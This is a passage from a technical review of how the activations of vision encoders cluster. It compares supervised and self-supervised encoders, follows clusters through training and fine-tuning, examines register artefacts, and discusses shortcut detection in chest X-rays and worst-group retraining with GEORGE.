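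The same doubt applies to ViT-S's lead over ResNet-50, which has a similar number of weights. Boubekki and colleagues attribute that lead to better "inductive biases", the assumptions built into an architecture. This explanation is odd because vision transformers are known for having few such assumptions, as Walmer and colleagues also point out.

Another possibility is that the ViT-B represents objects well, but not in the activations that NAVE clusters. Lowe and colleagues also used PyTorch's ViT-B/16, probably with the same weights, and clustered whole photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes. They obtained an AMI of 61%, compared with 69% for a supervised ResNet-50, so the network captures useful information about whole images. Its classifier uses only the class token, so the loss doesn't require the patch tokens in the last block to keep describing their own parts of the image. In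 the first version of the paper, NAVE clusters only that block of a ViT.

Walmer and colleagues found such a change in the supervised and CLIP transformers they studied. In the first half of the network, the class token's attention follows the main object fairly well. From about the middle onwards, it concentrates on a few scattered patches that have no obvious meaning and are the same across most of the later blocks. Walmer and colleagues suspect that these blocks no longer extract information about the scene and instead compute the final output. Scoring the clusters from an earlier block of the same ViT-B would show whether this explains the result.

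Patches with unusually long activation vectors are a less likely cause, because adding registers raised DINOv2 ViT-B/14's score by only 1.9 points. An untrained ViT-B would also be a useful baseline, because the current baseline is a different network.

### Objects and parts

NAVE's score depends on the outlines of clusters. Walmer and colleagues tested something else, which is whether an encoder gives similar activations to objects of the same kind. They compared six ViT-B/16 encoders:

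- a supervised one, from timm;
- CLIP, trained on 400 million images with captions;
- DINO and MoCo-v3 (MoCo-v3 is "contrastive", meaning that it also pushes crops of different photographs apart, and *Teaching Matters* puts DINO in the same group);
- MAE and BEiT, which resembles MAE but predicts a code for each hidden patch instead of its pixels.

The procedure has four steps.

1. Enlarge each photograph until its shorter side is 448 pixels, cut it into tiles of 224 × 224, and run each tile through the encoder. This doubles the density of the grid in each direction.
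2. For every object that people have outlined, average the activations of the patches inside the outline.
3. Cluster these averages with k-means and calculate purity, using the object's class as the true class.
4. Repeat for each of the twelve blocks, and then do the same for parts of objects, such as heads and wheels.

For objects, the supervised encoder and CLIP have by far the highest purity, followed by DINO and MoCo-v3, with MAE and BEiT well behind. For parts, the supervised encoder is still first, but DINO and MoCo-v3 are close behind it and ahead of CLIP, and the gap to MAE and BEiT is smaller. Purity generally peaks around blocks 9 to 11, but earlier for BEiT, whose last blocks have to convert the representation back into a prediction for each patch. Using the last block by default therefore puts some encoders at a disadvantage.

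Walmer and colleagues conclude that contrastive training can work better for tasks that involve parts. But they clustered objects in photographs from COCO and parts in photographs from PartImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with the parts outlined. DINO and MoCo-v3 may have overtaken CLIP on parts because they had trained on ImageNet and CLIP had not. Clustering whole objects from PartImageNet would test this.

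Their other experiments offer a partial check, because they also depend on which activations are closest together, but without clustering them. The table gives each encoder's best result, with the block that produced it in brackets.

| Encoder | ImageNet class from nearest neighbours | Following an object through a video | Matching points between objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.8% (12) | 0.59 (8) | 28.6% (9) |
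| CLIP | 75.8% (12) | 0.60 (9) | 30.7% (8) |
| DINO | 76.1% (12) | 0.60 (12) | 28.3% (9) |
| MoCo-v3 | 71.6% (12) | 0.61 (11) | 25.9% (9) |
| MAE | 45.2% (12) | 0.54 (12) | 22.7% (11) |
| BEiT | 26.8% (8) | 0.58 (9) | 24.1% (8) |

The task in the last column is to find the patch in a second photograph that corresponds to a marked point in the first, such as the same ear on another cat. This task also depends on parts but uses other photographs, and CLIP scores higher on it than both DINO and MoCo-v3. That fits the idea that familiar photographs helped the contrastive encoders on PartImageNet. But the test used only 20 pairs of photographs for each of 18 kinds of object, so CLIP's 2.4-point lead over DINO isn't decisive.

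The two encoders that do best on objects are the only two trained with human labels or captions, but they also trained on the most photographs, so either difference could explain their lead. The ranking also changes with network size. A larger BEiT has part clusters about as pure as those of the best encoders, while larger MAEs do worse on parts than the small MAE.

### Datasets far from ImageNet

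Lowe and colleagues used only encoders trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet, so that the training photographs were the same for all of them. They compared supervised networks with DINO, MoCo-v3, MAE and VICReg. VICReg keeps the activations for crops of one photograph similar while preventing the numbers in the activation from duplicating one another. They used both ResNet-50 and ViT-B where weights were available.

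Before clustering the photographs, they usually reduced the activations with UMAP, which places each point near its original neighbours in a space with fewer dimensions. They tuned six clustering procedures, including k-means and hierarchical clustering, only on ImageNet, and averaged the AMI over all six. The 26 test datasets fall into five groups by their distance from ImageNet. The table leaves out MAE, which did badly almost everywhere.

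| Test datasets | Examples | Self-supervised minus supervised | Change after fine-tuning on ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same domain | ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | −9.8 | +11.1 |
| Same classes, altered images | Sketches, swapped backgrounds | −7.5 | +8.1 |
| Similar images, new classes | Indoor scenes | −10.7 | +11.0 |
| Fine-grained classes | Birds, cars, aircraft | No significant difference | +0.1 |
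| Distant | Faces, tumours under a microscope, satellite images | +4.1 | −5.8 |

Measured by AMI, supervised encoders give clusters closer to the true classes on datasets similar to ImageNet, while self-supervised encoders do better on datasets very different from it. This makes sense because supervised training teaches a network which differences matter for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and differences that don't matter for those classes may still be important in images of tumours.

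The last column is better evidence for that explanation than the one before it. Lowe and colleagues continued training the self-supervised encoders with ImageNet's labels, so each encoder can be compared before and after, with the same architecture and photographs. The clusters improved on datasets close to ImageNet and got worse on distant ones, except for MAE, which improved in every group. With MAE included, the fine-tuned encoders were 1.3 points below the purely supervised ones on the distant datasets. An ideal control would continue the training for just as long without labels.

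The comparison with supervised encoders is less secure, even though most of the differences are statistically significant. The tests treat each pair of encoder and dataset as a separate observation, but every self-supervised encoder is compared with one of only two supervised networks. If PyTorch's ViT-B is unusually weak, as NAVE's scores suggest, that weakness affects every ViT comparison. Lowe and colleagues assume that other supervised losses would give similar results, but Nguyen and Kornblith's poor results with squared error are a reason to doubt this.

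The average for fine-grained classes combines opposite results. Supervised encoders do better on birds and cars, while self-supervised encoders do better on flowers and aircraft. Lowe and colleagues suspect that similarity to ImageNet again explains the difference, which is plausible because ImageNet has dozens of bird classes and hardly any flower classes.

None of the encoders produces clusters that match the classes well when the classes are fine enough. On iNaturalist 2021, which has 10,000 species, the clusters match broad categories such as kingdom and phylum well, but even the best encoder's clusters account for only about 10% of the information in the species labels, after correction for chance. At the species level, the differences between objectives are small compared with how far every encoder is from separating the species.

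### Objects and backgrounds

Lowe and colleagues tested whether the training objective affects how much an encoder groups photographs by background. They used edited photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes. In some, the object is blacked out or its bounding box is covered with background texture. In others, the object is placed on a background from another photograph, of either the same class or a random class. The table gives AMI in per cent.

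| Encoder | Original | Object blacked out | Object covered | Background from same class | Random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 69 | 47 | 26 | 71 | 60 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v3 | 70 | 35 | 17 | 60 | 48 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 70 | 32 | 22 | 59 | 43 |
| ResNet-50, VICReg | 69 | 30 | 19 | 58 | 40 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 61 | 52 | 27 | 66 | 51 |
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3 | 62 | 41 | 23 | 65 | 44 |
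| ViT-B, DINO | 72 | 43 | 25 | 73 | 61 |

When the object is blacked out, the supervised clusters match the classes much better than the self-supervised ones. Lowe and colleagues take this as a sign that supervised encoders hold more information about backgrounds, but much of the difference may come from recognising silhouettes, because blacking out an object leaves its outline visible. When texture covers the whole bounding box, the supervised lead shrinks to between 4 and 9 points for the ResNets and between 2 and 4 for the transformers.

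Random backgrounds lower the scores of most self-supervised encoders more than those of supervised encoders. Lowe and colleagues describe the effect as nearly twice as large, but this holds only for the ResNets and only relative to each encoder's own score (an average loss of 25%, compared with 14%). The ResNets lose 12 to 18 percentage points with self-supervision and 11 with labels. Lowe and colleagues explain the difference by noting that self-supervised training pushes a network to give every photograph, including its background, its own activation. Training with labels rewards a network for prioritizing the object.

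DINO's ViT-B doesn't fit this pattern. It loses less than the supervised ViT-B, while DINO's ResNet-50 loses more than the supervised ResNet-50, so the effect of an objective can evidently depend on the architecture. Lowe and colleagues suggest that attention lets the transformer focus on the object in a way a ResNet can't. But MoCo-v3's transformer also has attention and loses the most of all the encoders in the table, so attention isn't enough without a suitable objective.

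### How the measure affects the ranking

Suppose one encoder gives all patches of dogs and cats nearly the same activation, far from that of any sofa. Its clusters outline every pet on a sofa accurately, so it gets a high AP@50, but they don't separate dogs from cats. Another encoder separates dogs from cats but puts their legs in the same cluster as the sofa. It would do badly on AP@50 but well in Walmer and colleagues' test, where people supply the outlines and the encoder only has to give similar activations to objects of the same class.

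The untrained baseline looks very different from one study to another. On VOC07, an untrained ViT-S reaches about two thirds of the best score for a model of its size, because edges and colours are often enough to produce a box that fits. Lowe and colleagues found that the clusters of untrained networks barely matched the true classes. The evidence that training makes a large difference is therefore much stronger for classes than for outlines.

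The finding that MAE and BEiT cluster poorly also concerns classes. Walmer et al. and Lowe et al. both found that MAE's activations group photographs poorly by class. But in following an object through a video, BEiT is within 0.03 of the best encoder and MAE within 0.07. After fine-tuning on ImageNet labels, MAE gave the best clusters of all the supervised and fine-tuned encoders in every group of datasets, so its pretraining must have produced useful features that had little influence on the distances between activations before fine-tuning.

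The clustering score also depends on which classes are treated as correct. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Lowe and colleagues noticed that images were clustered more by the colour and font of the digits than by which digit they showed. Such clusters score poorly on AMI because the labels name the digit. An encoder trained with labels has an advantage whenever the test classes resemble the training classes, and this alone could explain much of its lead on datasets similar to ImageNet.

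The encoders in these comparisons are all older than DINOv3, and the rankings may not carry over to it. Repeating the comparison with newer encoders would also be hard, because as training sets grow to cover more of what people photograph, fewer test datasets are unlike the training images. Lowe and colleagues already had this problem with DINOv2.

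## How clusters form during training and shift under fine-tuning

The encoders compared so far had all finished training. To find out when their groupings formed, an analyst needs checkpoints, which are copies of a network's weights saved at intervals during training. The analyst runs the same photographs through every checkpoint and clusters each checkpoint's activations separately.

### Following a cluster between checkpoints

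The photographs should be held out of training, because a network can memorise arbitrary labels for its training images, as in Yang and colleagues' random splits. $K$ should also stay the same. Training can change which photographs the clusters contain and how well they match the true classes, but the clusters don't first appear at a certain epoch, because k-means returns $K$ clusters even for random weights.

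AMI measures the match at each checkpoint, but a steady AMI can hide photographs changing clusters. To follow one cluster, the analyst has to find its successor at the next checkpoint, for example by counting shared photographs. If $A$ is a cluster at one checkpoint and $B$ a cluster at the next, a simple score is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Suppose a cluster at epoch 50 has 40 photographs and one at epoch 60 has 45, with 35 in both. The two clusters contain 50 different photographs in total, so their Jaccard similarity is $J = 35/50 = 0.7$, and the later cluster is probably the successor. If the original 40 photographs instead divide into two new clusters of 20, each has a similarity of 0.5 to the original, and the analyst should record a split.

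Some of the change in clusters between checkpoints comes from the clustering algorithm. Running k-means twice on one checkpoint with different starting centroids shows how much. Ward's method always gives the same result for the same data, but a tiny change in the activations can alter an early merge and the merges that follow from it.

### Subclasses during supervised training

Nguyen and Kornblith trained a VGG-16 on broad labels, tested it on the hidden subclasses, and tracked AMI in its layers over 400 epochs. AMI fluctuated in most layers throughout training with the natural hierarchies. With the shuffled version of entity-13, where each broad class combines four unrelated subclasses, AMI barely changed in most layers after epoch 100 and kept improving only in the last fully connected layers.

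A likely reason the clusters settled so early is that unrelated subclasses are far apart. Once a network separates birds from chairs, moderate changes to its weights won't move many photographs across the gap. Four kinds of bird overlap much more, so small changes can send many photographs to a different cluster. Smaller weight updates can't explain the early settling, because Nguyen and Kornblith lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, and at epoch 100 it was still about 85% of its maximum.

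Most cluster assignments differed between separate training runs, but they matched fairly well in the last few layers of networks trained on shuffled classes. Agreement was highest in the layers where the clusters also matched the subclasses best, such as VGG-16's first fully connected layer. Clusters that reappear after a new random initialization therefore seem to be the ones that stay stable during training, although Nguyen and Kornblith did not measure agreement between epochs of a single run.

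The continued improvement in the last layers is compatible with neural collapse, because subclasses can become relatively more distinct even as the whole class contracts.

### Photographs first, classes more slowly

Self-supervised training is a cleaner setting for studying how classes emerge, because the network never sees a class label. In *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet variants on CIFAR-100 with VICReg for 1,000 epochs.

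They measured how well the activations group by photograph and by class. For the photographs, they made 100 altered copies of each of 500 training images, plus another 20 of each for testing. For the classes, they used the 100 labels of CIFAR-100, which the network had not seen.

Instead of running a clustering algorithm, they calculated the average activation $\mu_c$ of each group and assigned every image to the nearest average:

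$$h(x)=\arg\min_c \lVert f(x)-\mu_c\rVert.$$

Matching each image's activations to the nearest group average is the assignment step of k-means, with the true groups supplying the centroids. It tests whether the groups are compact enough for k-means to preserve, but not whether k-means would find them from a random start. At the end of training, the nearest average was correct for almost every altered copy. When images were grouped by class, it was correct for about 41% of training images, compared with 1% for guessing.

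To follow the process over time, Ben-Shaul and colleagues divided this accuracy by the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the same activations. A ratio near 1 means that simple distances separate the groups about as well as the classifier does. For photographs, the ratio reached at least 0.9 by epoch 100 and then levelled off. For classes, it kept growing and ended at about 0.75. (The paper describes both ratios as divided by their starting values, but a growing ratio would then end above 1, so these figures are presumably the undivided ones.)

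Ben-Shaul and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network first groups the copies of each photograph and then groups the photographs by class. The curves are better evidence that both kinds of grouping happen together at different speeds, since the class groups also improved while the photograph groups were still forming. The photograph test is also easier because it uses new copies of familiar images, while the class test uses images the network has never seen.

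### What drives the class clusters

VICReg's loss has a part that pulls copies together and a part that prevents all activations from becoming the same:

$$L=\lambda\, s(Z,Z')+\mu\,[v(Z)+v(Z')]+\nu\,[c(Z)+c(Z')].$$

$Z$ and $Z'$ are the network's outputs for two sets of altered copies. The term $s$ is the average squared distance between the outputs for matching copies. The term $v$ penalises outputs that vary too little between photographs, and $c$ penalises numbers in the output that duplicate one another. Ben-Shaul and colleagues set $\lambda=\mu=25$ and $\nu=1$.

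During training, $s$ hardly improved. The loss fell mainly because $v$ and $c$ fell, while a linear classifier's accuracy on the classes rose. Ben-Shaul and colleagues conclude that $v$ and $c$, the regularisation terms, drive the grouping by class.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Two quantities can improve together without one causing the other, and a term that stays flat can still be necessary. Without $s$, a network could satisfy $v$ and $c$ with varied, unrelated outputs that don't group images by class. The classes may emerge because the network has to spread photographs out while keeping altered copies together, which is easier if it relies on features such as shape that survive cropping and colour changes. Changing the weights $\mu$ and $\nu$ partway through training would test the conclusion more directly. Ben-Shaul and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain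 how regularisation would produce groups that match human classes.

An experiment with a second network gives better evidence that the self-supervised network favours meaningful groups over arbitrary ones. A separate ResNet-18 was trained with labels, and its predictions at different epochs were used as alternative classes. At epoch 0 its random weights divided the images arbitrarily, and by the end its predictions matched the true classes. During its own training, the self-supervised network's activations became much better at predicting the later, more meaningful divisions, but hardly improved on the most random ones.

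For each pair of classes they also calculated

$$V_{ij}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_i+\mathrm{Var}_j}{2\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2},$$

the spread within the two classes relative to the distance between their averages. If both variances are 1 and the averages are 2 apart, $V_{ij}$ is 0.25. Moving the averages 4 apart lowers it to about 0.06, even though neither class has become tighter. Something like this happened in training. Compared with the random divisions, the true classes moved further apart, while their relative spread stayed fairly constant.

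The best layer also depended on how fine the classes were. Linear classifiers did best on the 100 fine classes of CIFAR-100 somewhat before the final layers, while the 20 broad classes gained relatively more from the deepest layers. An analyst who follows only the last layer through training may therefore underestimate how well the network separates fine classes.

A supervised network grouped its training images perfectly, but a self-supervised one, trained with VICReg, did slightly better on new images. The supervised network seems to have trained without altered copies of the images, which VICReg always uses. Adding them considerably improved its result on new images, so the slight advantage of self-supervision may not hold in a fair comparison.

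### Long activations in background patches

Training can also create clusters that don't correspond to anything in the image. In large vision transformers, the activation vectors with unusually large norms often belong to patches of plain background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that in DINOv2's largest encoder, which has 40 blocks, these vectors appear around block 15 and only after about a third of training. Of the six encoder sizes in the paper, only the three largest have them.

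The patches with unusually long activations carry information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network has learned to reuse patches with little content of their own as storage. They therefore added registers, extra lists of numbers that enter the network alongside the patches and can store this information instead. After DINOv2 was trained with four registers, only the registers had unusually long activations.

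Boubekki and colleagues used NAVE to check whether the problem affects clusters. The table gives AP@50 for DINOv2 encoders with five clusters, without and then with registers.

| Encoder | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/14 | 66.0, then 66.5 | 67.1, then 66.4 | 66.2, then 65.7 |
| ViT-B/14 | 63.8, then 65.7 | 64.0, then 66.8 | 64.0, then 65.4 |

They conclude that registers make no significant difference, and that the artefacts stay in the background and leave objects intact. For ViT-S, the score differences do look like noise. For ViT-B, the scores rise with registers on all three datasets, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise because VOC12 and COCO20k each have more than 10,000 photographs. However, the encoders with registers come from separate training runs, so registers may not be the cause.

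More importantly, AP@50 would miss most of the damage. NAVE's localisation test computes a separate inner box for each connected piece of a cluster and keeps the best match. If the encoder gave a patch of sky the same activation as a dog, the two would share a cluster, but the dog would still get its own box and the score wouldn't change. The test also uses only small and medium encoders, the sizes in which Darcet and colleagues found no outliers, so registers may have had little to fix.

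The example maps also fit the conclusion poorly. In one of the four photographs that Boubekki and colleagues show, the ViT-S artefacts share a cluster with a meaningful part of the scene. They also note that some artefacts remain in encoders with registers. If registers remove the long activations, something else must cause these artefacts.

A better test would mark the patches with the longest activations, count how many lie inside objects, and record which clusters they join. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) marks the longest 2% to compare outliers with ordinary patches. This cutoff would label 2% of patches as outliers even in an encoder that had no real ones, so the comparison between the two groups matters more than the number of outliers.

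Removing the outliers without retraining would also help. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traces them to a small set of neurons and moves those neurons' large values into an extra, untrained token when the network processes an image. Clustering one encoder's activations with and without this change would avoid comparing separately trained networks.

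### A problem that may start earlier

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high-norm activations are only a late symptom. They attribute the underlying problem to coarse supervision combined with global attention. The loss depends only on the output for the whole image, so the network gets no signal about which patches contain the object. Attention lets every patch receive information from every other, and most patches are background. The network can therefore lower the loss by spreading information about the object into background patches and reading it from there.

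The Point-in-Box score is the percentage of images in which the patch most similar to the class token lies inside the object's bounding box. Similarity is measured as the cosine similarity between the patch's activation and the class token. For a ResNet, which has no class token, the average activation is used instead.

| Training | ResNet | ViT | ViT with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
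| DINO | 71.1 | 45.3 | not given |
| Captions (OpenCLIP) | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

Registers don't help, and DINO's ViT scores low despite having no unusually long activations. This is good evidence that activation length doesn't fully explain the transformers' low scores. Their use of a class token where ResNets use an average probably doesn't fully explain them either. When Shi and colleagues replaced a supervised transformer's class token with an average over patches, its success rate at locating objects on VOC07 rose only from 14.1% to 15.3%.

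Shi and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and calculated the score throughout training. The transformer's score barely changed, going from about 42% to 44%, while its classification accuracy rose steadily. They conclude that the bias towards the background exists from the start of training, long before the outliers in DINOv2 appear.

But a flat score of 42% could also reflect chance. If the boxes cover about 42% of an average image, a patch picked at random would get the same score, and Shi and colleagues don't report this baseline. Their masking experiment is more convincing for the finished network. Hiding more than half of the patches, beginning with those most similar to the class token, slightly raised a ViT-B/16's accuracy. Hiding the least similar patches instead lowered it by up to 60% when 70% of the patches were missing. So the network's accuracy often doesn't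 depend on the original content of the patches that most resemble its summary of the image.

Two experiments tested the proposed causes, one by changing patch size and the other by restricting attention. Enlarging the patches from 16 to 28 pixels reduced the share of background patches by about 10% and raised the Point-in-Box score from 44% to 52%, but accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. Limiting attention to small windows in every layer of a ViT-S raised the score from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. The attention experiment supports the proposed explanation fairly directly. The patch experiment is weaker evidence about coarse supervision, because the network still trained on one label per image. Training with labels for individual patches would test the role of coarse supervision better.

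The proposed remedy changes how the network summarizes the image. For each number in the summary, the network averages only the patches whose values change little under a smoothing filter. This raised the supervised ViT's score from 42.7% to 55.1% and also removed the unusually long activations, which suggests that the two problems are related.

Shi and colleagues did not cluster the patches, and their results don't directly contradict NAVE's. A background patch can contain information about a dog and still be closer to other background patches than to the dog. NAVE would then outline the dog correctly, but an analyst would be wrong to assume the background cluster contains only information about the background.

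Shi and colleagues' segmentation results are also relevant to NAVE's score for a supervised ViT-B/16, which was no better than that of an untrained network. When they separated objects from backgrounds by similarity to the class token, a supervised ViT-B/16 again did worse than a ViT-S/16, with an average overlap of 22.3% compared with 29.5%. If both were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, as seems likely, differences in training data can't explain the gap. Larger supervised transformers may represent objects less cleanly, as Boubekki and colleagues suspected.

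### Fine-tuning as a shift

Fine-tuning is easier to follow than training from random weights because the encoder starts with meaningful clusters. The fine-tuned model also starts from the original model's weights, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's is more meaningful than it would be for two separately trained networks. Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, use such differences to describe how clusters move in multimodal models, where an image encoder passes its output through a connector to a language model that writes a caption or answers a question.

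The procedure compares an original model $a$ with a fine-tuned version $b$.

1. Choose a fixed set of images, usually ones for which the model's caption contains a certain word, such as "dog".
2. Record one activation per image from the same layer of each model. Call them $a_m$ and $b_m$ for image $m$.
3. Run k-means on each model's activations. Each centroid represents a concept.
4. Describe each concept by the images that express it most strongly and by the words that the language model's output layer associates with its centroid.
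5. For each original concept $k$, find the set $A_k$ of images for which it is the strongest concept, and average their changes:

$$\Delta_k=\frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m\in A_k}(b_m-a_m).$$

6. Add this shift vector to the original centroid, and compare the result with the fine-tuned concepts.

The comparison can use the words from step 4. If a shifted concept has ten words and shares six with a fine-tuned concept, their overlap is 60%.

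Khayatan and colleagues report that fine-tuning changed some concepts slightly, while others appeared or disappeared. Shift vectors could reconstruct most of the fine-tuned concepts from the original ones. Adding such vectors to the original model's activations could also change its output, which is some evidence that the model uses those directions.

The reconstruction is less surprising than it sounds. If $A_k$ is exactly the original k-means cluster, its centroid $u_k$ is the average of its activations, so

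$$u_k+\Delta_k=\frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m\in A_k}a_m+\frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m\in A_k}(b_m-a_m)=\frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m\in A_k}b_m.$$

The shifted centroid is the average fine-tuned activation of the images that formed the original cluster, so a successful reconstruction shows that these images still roughly belong together after fine-tuning. However, calculating the shift vector requires the fine-tuned model. Khayatan and colleagues suggest that shift vectors could reduce the need for further training, but that would require vectors from one fine-tuned model to work in new cases.

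An average shift can also hide a split within a cluster. For example, a cluster might contain images of two brown dogs and two black dogs, all with an activation of 10. Fine-tuning the model to mention colours moves the brown dogs to 13 and the black dogs to 7. The average shift is zero, so the method predicts a centroid at 10, although none of the images are there any more. k-means on the fine-tuned activations would find two clusters, at 7 and 13. Reporting how much the individual changes $b_m-a_m$ vary within each cluster would reveal the split.

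The activations come from inside the language model, so these concepts could change even if the image encoder stayed the same. The procedure should work equally well on a vision encoder alone. In Lowe and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on ImageNet labels improved some groupings and damaged others, and the procedure could show which clusters moved. Measuring how much of each shift is repeatable would require a second fine-tuning run on the same data.

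### Traces of an earlier objective

If fine-tuning mostly shifts existing clusters, some effects of earlier training should survive it. Kibria and Lafond tested this with saliency maps instead of clusters in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026). They trained one copy of an ImageNet-pretrained ViT-B/16 to classify the bird species in CUB200 and another to help write captions for the same photographs. They then fine-tuned both copies to classify the birds, using identical settings.

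The copies ended with similar accuracy, 85.7% after classification and 84.7% after captioning. But the captioning copy placed less of its saliency on the background than the classification copy did (61% vs. 69% by one method, 56% vs. 61% by another). Its saliency also followed labelled parts such as beaks and wings slightly more closely.

The bird captions leave out the background, which could explain the difference. A second experiment, on photographs of cats and dogs, makes this less likely to be the only reason, because those captions also described the surroundings and captioning still reduced background saliency by about five percentage points. With a larger ViT-L/16 on the birds, the reduction was six points by one saliency method but less than one by the other.

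Kibria and Lafond report extremely small p-values from 8,646 paired comparisons, but these comparisons use the same 2,882 test photographs in each of three training runs. The evidence that the objective matters therefore rests on three runs, all of which showed an effect in the same direction. The final fine-tuning also made only five passes through the data and used a lower learning rate for the encoder than the first stage did, so longer fine-tuning might remove more of the difference.

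The result fits Kondapaneni and colleagues' finding that encoders pretrained with DINO and MAE still differed after fine-tuning on birds. But saliency maps show which regions influence a prediction, and two encoders can rely on different regions while grouping photographs the same way. Clustering the same held-out bird photographs before and after the final fine-tuning would show whether the captioning copy also keeps different groups.

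## Shortcuts and poisoned examples in the training set

Kibria and Lafond's bird classifiers placed more than half of their saliency on the background. Backgrounds often help to predict a label, and so can a watermark, a hospital's lettering or a medical device. A network that relies on such a feature has learned a shortcut, which works on the training set but fails when the feature no longer occurs with the label. Researchers also call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), relied on his questioners' subtle facial expressions.

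Clustering may expose a shortcut because images with the shortcut feature and images without it can form separate groups under one label. An analyst who looks at the groups may then notice a difference that the labels don't record.

### Chest drains

Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a convolutional network trained on CXR14, a set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The researchers then recorded whether each pneumothorax in the test set had a drain.

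Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it. The AUC was 0.87 for all pneumothoraces, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients who were already being treated. The network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. They call this problem hidden stratification, in which one label covers several subgroups and an average conceals poor performance on some of them.

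The radiologist had already found the drains when the researchers tested whether clustering could have found them. They ran k-means on the last-layer activations of all the test images labelled as pneumothorax, with $K$ from 2 to 5. For each $K$, they considered only clusters of more than 100 images and picked the two whose error rates differed most. They then kept the pair whose centroids were furthest apart. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the cluster with the lower error rate and 17% of those in the other.

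That contrast is striking, but the 84% is close to the 80% for the whole class. If the chosen pair came from $K=2$, the high-error cluster must have held only about 6% of the images, and about a quarter of the patients without a drain. A radiologist who looked at that cluster would probably notice the missing drains, but someone would still have to check the other images to find most of the untreated patients.

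The same procedure failed on MURA, a set of X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands labelled as normal or abnormal. The network's AUC ranged from 0.98 for abnormal images with metal hardware to 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. But the clusters barely separated these two groups. Hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%.

The gap in AUC also doesn't prove that the CXR14 network used the drains as a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had expected the network to do better on images with drains partly because these images were more common and more accurately labeled, and either difference could widen the gap. Running the images through the network again with the drains digitally removed would test for the shortcut directly.

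### Retraining on the clusters

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) use clusters to improve a network as well as inspect it. Their method, GEORGE, has four steps.

1. Train a network on the broad labels in the usual way.
2. Take the activations from the layer before the output and reduce their dimensions with UMAP.
3. Cluster the images of each class separately.
4. Train a new network that treats every cluster as a group and tries to lower the loss of the worst group:

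$$\min_f\;\max_k\;\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in S_k}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $S_k$ is a cluster of $n_k$ images and $\ell$ is the loss for one image.

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all images, so a small group has little influence. Suppose 95 images have a loss of 0.1 each and 5 have a loss of 2 each, for an average of 0.195. A change that halves the loss of the five but raises the others to 0.2 would increase the average to 0.24. This change would be worse under the ordinary training objective but better under GEORGE's, because the worst group's loss falls from 2 to 1.

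Step 3 has to find small clusters, since the groups that a network serves badly are often rare. Plain k-means tended to miss them. Sohoni and colleagues therefore choose $K$ with the silhouette score, then split the clusters further and discard the splits that look spurious. For an image whose average distance is $a$ to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ to the nearest other cluster, the silhouette score is

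$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

An average near 1 means that the clusters are well separated, and an average near 0 means that they overlap.

GEORGE was tested on three benchmarks, each with a known rare group. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell land birds from water birds, and 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 6% of the blond people are men. In U-MNIST, the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5, and 95% of the 8s have been removed.

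| Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, GEORGE | All images, standard training | All images, GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 94.6% |
| U-MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 98.1% |

Accuracy on the worst group rises by about 13 percentage points on Waterbirds and CelebA, while overall accuracy falls by one or two points. The gain of up to 22 points in the abstract of *No Subclass Left Behind* comes from another experiment on Waterbirds (60.7% to 83.3%). In that experiment, the researchers chose the final version of the network using a validation set that gave the rare groups more weight than they had in training. An analyst who doesn't know the rare groups can't deliberately build such a set, but might happen to have one.

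The clusters behind these gains are far from pure. On Waterbirds, one cluster captured 91% of the water birds photographed on land, but they made up only 19% of its images. The cluster is still useful because water birds on land are just 5% of the water birds in the training set, so their share rises almost fourfold when training with GEORGE focuses on this cluster. On CelebA, the best cluster raised the share of blond men from 6% to 14%.

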